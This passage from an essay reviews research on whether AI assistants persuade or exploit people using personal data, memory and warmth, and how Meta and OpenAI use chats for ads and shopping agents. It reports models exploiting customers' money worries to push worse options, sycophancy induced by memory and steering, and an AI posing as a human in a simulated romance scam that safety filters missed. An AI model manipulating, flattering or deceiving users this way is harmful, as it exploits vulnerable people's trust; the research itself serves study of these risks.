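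The newest models differed greatly. Under an open instruction to promote an option, Gemini 3.6 Flash used the customer's finances as leverage more often, and the increase was 21.6 percentage points larger when money was tight than when it wasn't. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the rejected option in at most 2.1 percent of its replies, and GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than other customers.

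Jiang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to recognise replies that exploit what a customer has disclosed. Given both the customer's message and the reply, the classifiers were right 83 percent of the time. Two recent general-purpose models averaged about 62 percent, and chance would give 50 percent. The classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data. A purpose-built detector might therefore catch some of what GPT-4o-mini missed in the booking setting, if its developers had anticipated the tactic.

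Nobody appears to have repeated the 2 percent experiment on a current leading model. GPT-6.1-sol mostly refused to push customers towards a worse choice, which shows that a developer can build such an assistant, but Jiang and colleagues only gave the models instructions and didn't train them on ratings. Llama-3-8B had also given mostly sound advice before Williams and colleagues began rewarding it for approval.

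## Experiments on whether knowing a person makes AI more persuasive

Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 that AI could change people's minds by targeting them individually. If they are right, an AI that has information about a person's traits and views should be more persuasive than the same AI without it. Testing this requires real people, because simulated users can only show whether a model learns to target them. Researchers have tested it mostly on political opinions. In the largest experiment, personal information made the AI only about 5% more persuasive.

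A proper test gives the same AI to two randomly chosen groups and withholds the personal information from one of them:

value of knowing the person = average change of opinion with the information − average change without it

Suppose a chatbot reads a woman's profile and then moves her opinion by ten points. If it would have moved her by nine points without the profile, the profile added one point. Several well-known results give only the total change, not the part due to the profile.

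### Tailored messages and live debates

In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues found that AI-written messages on health and other subjects were more persuasive when matched to people's psychological profiles. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024, since extended to late 2025), Simchon and colleagues found that people rated political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements fitted their personality. Such ratings are only indirect evidence, because people can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds.

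Salvi and colleagues came closer to a direct test in a 2025 *Nature Human Behaviour* study of live debates between people and GPT-4. Without personal information about the other debater, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human. With a little personal information, it was significantly more persuasive than a human. But both findings compare GPT-4 with people, and testing whether the information helped requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. If GPT-4 was already slightly more persuasive than people without the information, a small gain could have been enough to make its lead statistically significant.

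In an experiment before the 2024 American presidential election, voters explained their preferences in writing, and a chatbot that had read their explanations spent about six minutes arguing for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland. This experiment has a similar limit, because it measured the effect of the whole conversation and not how much the written explanations contributed.

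Other studies found less benefit from microtargeting, which means using data about individuals or small groups to tailor political messages to them. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that GPT-4's messages changed people's opinions, but microtargeted messages weren't necessarily more effective than good generic ones. Argyle (2025) tested four kinds of persuasive AI. All four changed attitudes and shifted support towards candidates who shared the AI's position, but neither microtargeting nor a conversation did much better than a single generic message.

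Personal information can also make a chatbot easier to persuade. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had 266 people either read an AI's statement on a controversial subject, debate the subject with a standard chatbot, or debate it with a chatbot that had personal information about them. People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbots' positions moved substantially towards their opponents'. Both shifts were larger when the chatbot had personal information. The chatbots' shift is the opposite of what a persuader wants, and it resembles the sycophancy that memory profiles caused in other experiments.

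### A test with 76,977 people

The best measurement comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, explained the rating in writing, typically talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

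Chance decided whether the model could use personal information, and the researchers supplied it in three ways:

- They put the participant's starting rating and written explanation into the model's prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. About half of these came with personal information, which covered the rating, the explanation and nine further facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion, and how much the issue mattered to the person.
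- They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. It chose the best of at least 12 possible replies, and about half the time it had the same personal information to go on.

Across all three methods, personal information added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 0.64, so the gain was probably real, but no method in any of the experiments added more than one point. Other changes mostly did more:

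| Change | Points added | Approximate relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 | 5 percent |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 27 percent |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 | 32 percent |
| Adding a reward model to leading commercial models | 0.63 | 6 percent |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training (projected) | 1.59 | 15 percent |

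Training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive. When a reward model chose its replies, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone with a good computer can run a model of that size, so safeguards in commercial assistants wouldn't stop them from using one to persuade people.

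This reward model worked much like Chai's, but it predicted changes of opinion instead of continued conversation. It learned from pooled feedback on what had persuaded thousands of people. For the open models, using this feedback increased persuasion about five times as much as using facts about the individual. For the leading commercial models, the two had about the same effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write such consistent replies that a reward model gains little by choosing among them. Their ranking of training above personalisation therefore depends heavily on the model, although OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 also raised its persuasive effect by 3.5 points.

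A small experiment could easily miss an effect of 0.43 points. The margin of error here was about 0.2 points either way, but with the same design and 3,000 people it would have been about one point, and the gain would usually have been indistinguishable from zero. Argyle's experiment may have missed a larger effect, the advantage of conversation over a single message. It found little benefit, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive. Small experiments that do detect a benefit from personalisation will tend to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large estimate reaches statistical significance. Chance could therefore explain some of the disagreement in this field.

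### More facts, and more false ones

The models were most persuasive when they made many claims that a reader could check. When told to argue with facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with an average of about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, two extra claims would increase persuasion more than all the information the researchers gave the models about a participant.

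The extra claims were less reliable. Telling GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. Reward models also reduced accuracy in open models, but only by about 2 points. The researchers also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions, training and personal information involved. These moved people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. About 30 percent of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent in an average conversation.

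False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. It seems more likely that a model pressed to make many claims also makes more false ones. People may still believe those false claims. Rules about personal data would not stop the most effective technique, because a persuader can use it on someone it knows nothing about.

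### Why personal information adds so little

Knowing someone is useful to a persuader only if different arguments work on different people. Suppose a company wants two users to switch to a new phone plan. These invented scores show how far each argument would move each user:

| Argument | User with money worries | User with poor reception |
|---|---|---|
| The plan costs less | 10 | 4 |
| The plan has better coverage | 4 | 10 |

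If the company sends both users the same argument, it moves them by 7 points on average. If it knows which user is which, it moves both by 10, a gain of 3. If it guesses correctly only 70 percent of the time, the average is 8.2 and the gain falls to 1.2. And if the argument about cost worked best on both users, knowing them would be worth nothing. In general,

gain from a perfect profile = average effect of the best argument for each person − effect of the single argument that works best on average

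A chatbot can avoid the problem by making both arguments. Someone who hears 25 claims has a good chance of hearing the one that matters most to her, even if the chatbot doesn't know which one that is. This may partly explain why long, factual conversations persuade people so well, and a profile would then add little. If so, personal information should matter most when there is room for only one argument, as in an advertisement or a notification. The results from Matz and Simchon fit this, but those from Hackenburg and Margetts don't, since tailoring didn't make their messages much more persuasive either.

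The conversation also narrows the gap between the two groups. In nine minutes of discussion, people reveal much of what they think and why, so a model without personal information can learn some of what the other model read in advance. The experiment measured the benefit of having this information a few minutes earlier, which is smaller than the benefit of having it at all.

The two best-known studies don't fit well with the common explanation that results conflict because some studies gave the AI too little information. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 minimal information and found an advantage over people, while Hackenburg and colleagues supplied participants' own reasons and up to nine further facts, and found a small gain. But neither study had anything close to the profile a commercial assistant can build over months. Details such as a person's age, party and opinion of a tax don't reveal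 when she is most anxious or whose advice she trusts.

Politics may also be an unusually poor subject for personalisation, because personal circumstances matter less in political questions than in personal decisions. The case for a new railway is much the same for everyone, but whether to take out a loan depends on the borrower's income, debts and plans. A lender who knows these details can choose an argument that fits, or avoid mentioning a fact that would put the borrower off. Research on persuasion has also long found that beliefs tied to someone's identity resist change, while weakly held ones shift fairly easily. This suggests that purchases would be easier to influence than votes, but not necessarily that a profile would help more, because generic arguments would work better too.

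People's opinions may be a poor guide to what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both opinions and actions, such as signing a petition or donating money. AI conversations had sizeable effects on actions, but a conversation's effect on opinions did not reliably indicate its effect on actions. Arguments dense with information were less effective at getting people to act. If persuasion techniques rank differently for actions than for opinions, personalisation could rank either higher or lower.

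The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments used personal information to argue for a policy, but nobody told them to look for a weakness and exploit it. Some of the models in the refund experiment described earlier used customers' money worries to push a worse option, but that experiment measured what the models wrote, not what real customers chose.

### Expert persuaders and eight weeks of covert argument

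AI can outperform very good human persuaders without a profile of the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026 and since updated) compared AI with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. The paper's description of the AI's instructions emphasises providing information and doesn't mention personal data about the listener.

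The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. It also beat professional canvassers, half of whom had held at least 10,000 such conversations, by 5.9 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The advantage therefore seems to have come from how much material the AI could produce, which again would require little knowledge of the listener.

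The human persuaders said that in 71 percent of their conversations they had relied less on facts than on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones built on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison isn't a clean test, but it gives no sign that getting to know a stranger for 15 minutes makes someone more persuasive.

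In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a chat about something else, Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. Claude used the same strategy with everyone, explaining concretely what a donation would achieve.

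In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This leaves open whether an assistant could maintain or increase such an effect by returning to the subject repeatedly.

The first long trial of covert AI persuasion found that it hardly worked (Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). The trial randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

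| | Change in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot had to know only one thing about each person: the opinion to argue against. Kalla doesn't mention any other personal data, so the trial tested repeated covert persuasion rather than the value of a detailed profile. It still shows how hard a profile can be to use. A chatbot that has to wait for someone to mention economic policy may get few chances, and it can't argue very forcefully without giving itself away. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

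That reasoning is convincing for politics but less so for personal decisions. The user with money worries may go weeks without mentioning economic policy, but she asks her assistant about her bills all the time. If she asks whether to take out a loan, she has raised the subject herself and expects the assistant to argue for an answer. An operator who wanted to influence her would only have to hide whose interests the advice served, without waiting for an opening or disguising that it was advice.

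### Profiles built over months

Researchers have begun to study the profiles that real assistants hold. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes an audit by 167 ChatGPT users in five closely contested states. A week after the November 2026 midterms, they used their own accounts to ask the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers were personalised, then rated how far each answer favoured either party.

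Memory changed the answers. Answers with and without it differed by 0.16 standard deviations more than two answers to the same question did. The answers also leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.08 standard deviations, although this could be due to chance. They weren't more partisan overall. When people asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT suggested a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, and memory made no substantial difference to that. These results are preliminary.

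The audit measured what ChatGPT wrote, not whether it changed anyone's mind. If the slight lean is real, it is towards what users already believe. In the presidential election experiment, talking to a chatbot that shared a voter's preference strengthened that preference. So a long-held profile, at least when nobody is trying to exploit it, is more likely to make people surer of their political views than to change them. Experiments that only look for changes of mind could miss this effect.

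Nobody appears to have tested whether an assistant can use a profile built over months to influence a decision about money, health or relationships, which is the case that matters most for the 2020 warning. Researchers could adapt the Princeton method by recruiting people who have used an assistant for a year and are about to choose between, say, two savings accounts that would suit them equally well. The assistant would recommend one account, with memory on for half the participants and off for the rest, and the researchers would record which account each person opened. Using equally good options would avoid harming anyone, but it would also remove any incentive to hide a drawback, so the result would probably understate what an unscrupulous lender could do.

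Such a trial would have to separate the effect of the assistant's information about a user from the effect of the user's relationship with it. In the study with expert persuaders, everyone was talking to a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from people we already know can be unusually effective. Someone who has confided in an assistant for a year may follow its advice because the advice draws on her circumstances or because she has come to trust the assistant. Her trust would remain even if the assistant's memory were switched off.

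## Trials of personalised assistants over days and weeks

Critch and Krueger worry about an assistant that gives a user months of good advice and then recommends a bad loan. A ten-minute experiment can't test for this, because the user has told the assistant little and has not yet had good advice from it. A longer trial can track whether the user comes to feel closer to the assistant, tells it more and acts more readily on its recommendations, all of which would have to happen before the loan.

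It can also separate two causes that normally occur together. The longer people use an assistant, the more they get used to it, and the more it learns about them. Researchers can randomly decide whose assistant has personal information, ask everyone the same questions after each session, and fit a formula such as

answer = a + b × session + c × personalised + g × session × personalised

Here "personalised" is 1 for people whose assistant has the information and 0 for everyone else. The number b is the change per session from repeated use, c is the initial difference due to personalisation, and g is the extra change per session that personalisation adds. If an assistant's growing knowledge of someone builds trust, g should be above zero.

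### Five days of relationship advice

Google DeepMind published a trial of this kind in September 2026. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, analysed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Chance put each person in one of three groups:

- **No personal data.** The chatbot started afresh every day.
- **Memory.** After each day's session, a model updated a summary of what the person had said so far, and the chatbot read it the next day.
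- **Survey.** The chatbot had a profile from the first day, based on a 26-minute questionnaire about things like personality, recent life events, values, politics and goals.

Both kinds of personalisation added information about the individual participant to the prompt, without any training on pooled feedback. Participants rated the chatbot 0.67 standard deviations more personalised with memory and 0.79 with the survey. The table shows how their other answers changed from one session to the next, also in standard deviations.

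| Answer after each session | Change per session without personal data | Extra change with memory | Extra change with survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.19 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | +0.12 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Usefulness of the chatbot | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Willingness to act on its advice | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.05 |

Almost all the growth came with repeated use. The only statistically significant extra change was 0.05, in the survey group's willingness to act on advice, and that group had started from a lower level.

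Participants rated their closeness to the AI by choosing one of seven pictures showing themselves and the AI. Without personal data, the average rose by about 0.6 of a step between the first session and the last. Averaged over the five days, memory added 0.025 of a step, with a margin of error of about 0.25 either way. The trial can't rule out a small effect of memory on closeness, but it makes a large one unlikely within a week.

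Repeated use may not explain all the growth either. The topics seem to have followed a set order, from the ingredients of a healthy relationship on the first day to an old hurt on the fourth and a difficult conversation the participant needed to have on the fifth. The topics alone could have made later sessions feel more intimate. The analysis also leaves out the roughly one in ten people who dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a six-week study of a chatbot that coached people to exercise, has the same weakness, since 18 participants didn't finish. Participants' opinions of that chatbot improved modestly over time and did not depend consistently on how empathetic it was.

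### Advice, disclosure and regret

After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may be put off by a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built any rapport. That can't be the reason in the memory group, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. But it had the same instructions to personalise as the survey group's chatbot, so the instructions probably caused at least part of the gap, as they may have in the experiments with memory profiles and sycophancy. By the fifth day, the survey group's gap had shrunk by roughly half.

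A separate task tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. Participants listed uses for a paperclip, believing that they would earn money for each valid one, and could copy from 20 suggestions by an AI assistant. Half were meant to be impossible, such as extending a Wi-Fi signal. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions (the differences were 0.05 and 0.07 standard deviations, well within chance). The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more from the valid list, which is little evidence of excessive trust. The task is a weak test of reliance because some "impossible" uses, such as weighing down paper, are debatable, and someone who rejects a bad suggestion about a paperclip might still follow bad advice about a loan.

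Memory seems to have affected disclosure most. Participants' ratings of how much they had revealed did not differ between groups. But when a model counted the pieces of personal information in their messages, the count rose by 0.13 standard deviations per session when the chatbot had no personal data, and by a further 0.08 when it had memory. The average was 3.3 pieces with memory and 3.0 without personal data, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People whose chatbot remembered them shared more opinions and personal experiences in particular. One likely reason is that when a chatbot mentions something from an earlier conversation, such as an argument with a sister, it prompts the user to say what happened next.

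If this result holds up, an assistant's memory can lead users to say more without noticing, which gives the assistant more to store. Both this result and the one on advice are exploratory, and neither is corrected for the number of comparisons in the paper.

Personalisation did not make people more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice. Allowing for how comfortable they were beforehand, participants in the control group, whose chatbot had no personal data, ended the week less comfortable asking friends (by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale) and experts (by 0.66) than asking the chatbot. The survey group, whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire, was 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than the control group was. Akbulut and colleagues think a chatbot that uses a questionnaire may seem more like a machine and so less like a replacement for a person. Every group used a chatbot, so the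 trial can't show that talking to one put people off human advisers. The question about chatbots also changed during the week, from chatbots in general to the one participants had just used.

Regret about sharing information was slightly higher with the survey (0.13 standard deviations) and with memory (0.08), but chance could explain both differences. Participants had little reason for regret yet, because nothing bad had come of what they shared. All groups became more accepting of people telling AI intimate things, but personalisation may have made participants slightly warier of asking chatbots for advice. The personalised groups finished less convinced than the control group that doing so is acceptable, by 0.23 standard deviations with memory and 0.16 with the survey.

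### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

An assistant's manner seems to affect users' attachment more than its memory does. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in spring 2025 in which 2,028 British adults talked to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how much the model behaved like a friend, whether people discussed emotional matters or government policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

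To control the model's friendliness, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers v that they added to the model's internal activity while it wrote:

new activity = original activity + λ × v

They trained the vector v on pairs of answers with a variant of DPO, so that adding it made friendly answers more likely. At λ = 1 the model joked, described feelings and claimed experiences of its own, while at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Users can't easily talk the model out of the style, which is the vector's advantage over a written instruction. When simulated users asked for a different style, the steered model hardly changed. The vector was the same for everyone, so only the memory condition involved learning about individuals.

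The table compares the three things the researchers varied, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Friendly rather than cold model | Emotional rather than political topics | Memory rather than none |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | no significant effect | no significant effect |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 | +3.0 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 | +4.5 |

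Memory had no effect on how much people liked the model, how helpful they found it, or their emotional and social health. Participants did notice the memory, as those with it scored the model 84 for remembering them and those without it scored the model 33. But friendly models without memory still seemed 13 points more personalised than cold ones. Warmth can apparently make people feel known, which leaves less for actual knowledge to add. Similarly, in *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, users whose chatbot could draw on data from a wearable device found it more personal but didn't rate its recommendations significantly better.

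The friendly models were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People's sadness about their conversations ending rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly more with friendly models. Most of that rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. At the end, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI.

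Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 percent of participants came to like the model less while missing it more. For every 23 people who talked to a friendly model instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, there was one more for every 11 people. The pattern is at most an early sign of dependence, because the classification counts any fall in liking and any rise in missing the model, however small.

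Assistants trained on pooled ratings are likely to be too friendly, because the ratings usually come from short conversations, when a friendly model is most appealing. This friendliness could also lead them to flatter users. In separate tests, the model gave sycophantic answers 37 percent of the time at λ = −1.5 and 89 percent at λ = 1.5, settings slightly more extreme than any in the trial.

The topic of conversation affected people's reliance on the AI more than the model's friendliness did. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones, while friendliness raised it by 2.7. The gap in reliance between topics grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, and the gap in how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts grew from 4 points to 9. However, a month of emotional conversations left people's emotional health slightly worse than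 a month of political ones did.

The two trials' results on closeness seem to conflict. Closeness rose over five days in the DeepMind trial, but the feeling of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week in the longer trial. The trials may have covered different stages. Kirk and colleagues first measured this feeling at the end of the first week, after five conversations, which is when the DeepMind trial stopped. People may warm to a chatbot for a few days and then gradually find it less understanding. This is only a guess, since the measures and topics also differed, but it is a good reason not to project five days of growth over a year.

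### Assistants that share the user's opinions

An assistant can also gain trust by agreeing with people. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) tested this in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, but only in single conversations of three to five minutes, so their study can't show how trust develops. They had 1,000 people in Britain discuss a subject such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich with GPT-5. They instructed the model to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal, and randomly varied whether it matched the participant.

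People trusted a model more, and found it warmer and more competent, when it agreed with their opinion. Each standard deviation of extra agreement went with an increase of 0.22 in trust. Matching the model's personality to the user's didn't help, and introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did, perhaps because neither side kept the conversation going.

Participants in Eder and colleagues' study thought the models that agreed with them were more persuasive, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of this may be statistical, since people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, which would look like moving towards the model that disagreed. People who agree also have less to argue about. Agreement could still help someone exploit a user's trust. For example, an assistant could agree with her about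 taxes for months, then use the trust it gained to recommend a loan. The study doesn't show whether trust carries over in this way, because it measured opinions only on the subject under discussion. Its model also agreed with participants only by chance, whereas an assistant that remembered a user's politics could agree with her every time.

### Trials without anyone trying to exploit the user

In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the DeepMind chatbot made conversations more emotional, so they instructed it not to. This was responsible, but it removed a behaviour that a product trained for engagement might well learn. They write that they changed the instructions for every group, yet the prompts in their appendix include this rule only for the personalised groups. If the prompts are complete, the rule is another possible reason why those groups were less willing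 to act on the advice.

The researchers also chose the topics and told the personalised chatbots to use only relevant facts. People choosing their own topics might return to the same worry every night, and a commercial assistant might also have access to their emails. Most importantly, the researchers gave the chatbots no aim that would lead them to give users bad advice. The trial can show whether memory makes people trust an assistant more, but not how a dishonest operator could exploit existing trust. Kalla's eight-week trial gave a chatbot a hidden aim, but the chatbot spent the time arguing rather than first gaining people's trust.

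Average effects may also hide the people most at risk. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent on it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that some users of AI companions came to depend on their companion for advice after it had repeatedly supported them.

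Kirk and colleagues collected data on influence but have kept the results for a separate paper. Each week, participants talked with the model about moral dilemmas and about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. The results could show whether people who have grown attached to a model are easier to influence, and whether memory makes any difference.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) comes closest to testing the whole sequence. In a simulated romance scam, participants exchanged messages with a partner who later asked them to download an app. When the partner was an AI posing as a human, 46 percent complied, compared with 18 percent when it was a person. Because the study compared AI with people, it doesn't show how much participants' disclosures helped the AI persuade them. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) adds that the conversations lasted a week and that popular safety filters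 flagged none of them, presumably because friendly messages look harmless until the request arrives.

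## Advertisers, merchants and attackers as users of the learned profile

In the romance-scam study, the partner who listened patiently wanted something from the victim. An ordinary assistant can be in a similar position if someone other than its user pays for its advice. A company may learn a user's preferences to serve her, then earn money from advertisers or shops that want her to choose differently. She can't easily tell whether an answer is meant to serve her or them.

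### Buying a washing machine

Suppose the user with money worries needs a new washing machine. Her assistant knows that her rent has gone up and that her flatmate works nights, and it finds two machines. These figures are invented:

| Machine | Value to her, minus the price | Payment to the operator if she buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $100 | $0 |
| Quiet | $80 | $40 |

An assistant that served only her would recommend the basic machine. One that also counted the operator's income would compare

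score = value to her + k × payment to the operator

where k is how much a dollar for the operator counts compared with a dollar for her. The quiet machine scores 80 + 40k, so it wins whenever k is above 0.5, and she ends up $20 worse off.

She can't see k or infer it from the recommendation. "This one won't wake your flatmate" is true, and an honest assistant would write the same thing to someone who valued quiet a little more. The more an assistant knows about her, the more likely it is to find a true reason for recommending the option that pays.

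Here the assistant uses what it knows about one person. A model trained on which answers led to sales across all users could learn the same bias towards the quiet machine, without anyone choosing a value for k.

### What Meta and OpenAI use to choose ads

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and ads on its apps in most regions. Someone who chats about hiking might then see ads for hiking boots. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 by October. The table compares Meta's announcement with the rules in OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

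| | Meta AI | ChatGPT, Free and Go plans |
|---|---|---|
| Used to choose ads | Text and voice chats, along with activity on Meta's apps | The current chat, general location and language; with personalisation on, also past chats, memories and reactions to ads |
| Excluded | Chats about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or union membership | No ads near sensitive topics such as health and politics, in temporary chats, or for users identified as under 18 |
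| What users can change | General ad and feed settings | Turn off personalisation or the use of memory, delete ad data, or give up ads in return for lower usage limits |

Neither list of excluded subjects mentions debt, though OpenAI's list only gives examples. OpenAI accepts some financial advertisers that meet its criteria. Unless OpenAI treats her debts as sensitive, she could ask about a washing machine she can't afford and be shown an ad for credit.

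Meta's announcement doesn't mention a setting that keeps AI chats out of ad targeting. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) reports that users can talk to Meta AI in Incognito Mode, which processes chats where Meta can't access them. But *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) points out that Facebook's privacy policy also covers what other people tell its AI about someone. A flatmate's chats could therefore add to a user's profile.

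ChatGPT users have more control. OpenAI didn't initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and people elsewhere can turn them off. Ads can still draw on the current chat, though, and someone who asks which washing machine to buy has already given advertisers their most useful clue. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model infers what the user intends over several turns of conversation. Samantha Jacobson, an OpenAI vice-president, told an advertising conference that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less", according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it doesn't sell detailed targeting, but the view fits the persuasion experiments, in which personal information added little.

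OpenAI gives advertisers totals such as views and clicks, but never anyone's chats or memories. Its privacy policy also lets it receive details of people's purchases from advertisers. Unlike advertisers, apps that a user connects to ChatGPT may receive relevant memories when permitted, if memory is on, as OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains. A shop might therefore learn more about a user through its app than through its ads.

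OpenAI labels its ads and keeps them out of ChatGPT's answers, but the labels have become less obvious. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* reports that the ads used to appear in a shaded box with "sponsored" at the top, but now have no box and a label off to one side. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, chatbots that represent a business and that people can open by clicking on its ad. Advertisers can also let AI adapt an ad's wording to the conversation, according to CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads*.

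### Agents that do the shopping

Personal agents can choose a washing machine and pay for it. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI launched its agents, Dots, three weeks later. Both work in the background on their own computers in the cloud, can send emails, and ask the user to approve each purchase.

A Dot uses past ChatGPT conversations and can connect to a user's email, calendar and files, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026). It might notice that the price of a television has dropped by $300 since the user bought it and draft a refund request. One OpenAI employee's Dot has learned that his wife likes matcha and which playgrounds suit his two-year-old, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers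 friends' dietary restrictions before a dinner party. Such profiles include information about people who never chose to use the agent. Hutchinson's *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data* (2026) reports that security researchers found that Muse extracted information about users' personal contacts.

Dots come with paid ChatGPT plans. Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* reports that Muse is free for most uses and costs $20 or $100 a month for heavier use. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects to profit over time by "taking a small fee from transactions", according to IBTimes Australia's *Meta Takes Muse AI Agent to 200 Million Small Businesses*. Merchants would reportedly pay that fee.

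If every shop paid Meta the same percentage of each sale, Meta would have no reason to favour any shop. It would still earn more if the user bought a more expensive machine, and nothing if a friend repaired her old one. Meta is also considering a fee for saving people money, which would reward it for finding a cheaper machine.

Both companies say they currently keep what their agents learn away from their ad businesses. Meta says Muse carries no ads and doesn't share conversations or stored data with its ad systems. OpenAI says it doesn't use information from Dots to target ads, but it hasn't ruled out placing ads in Dots. These promises cover where the profile goes but not how an agent ranks products, and OpenAI wouldn't tell Digiday how much weight a Dot gives to each factor.

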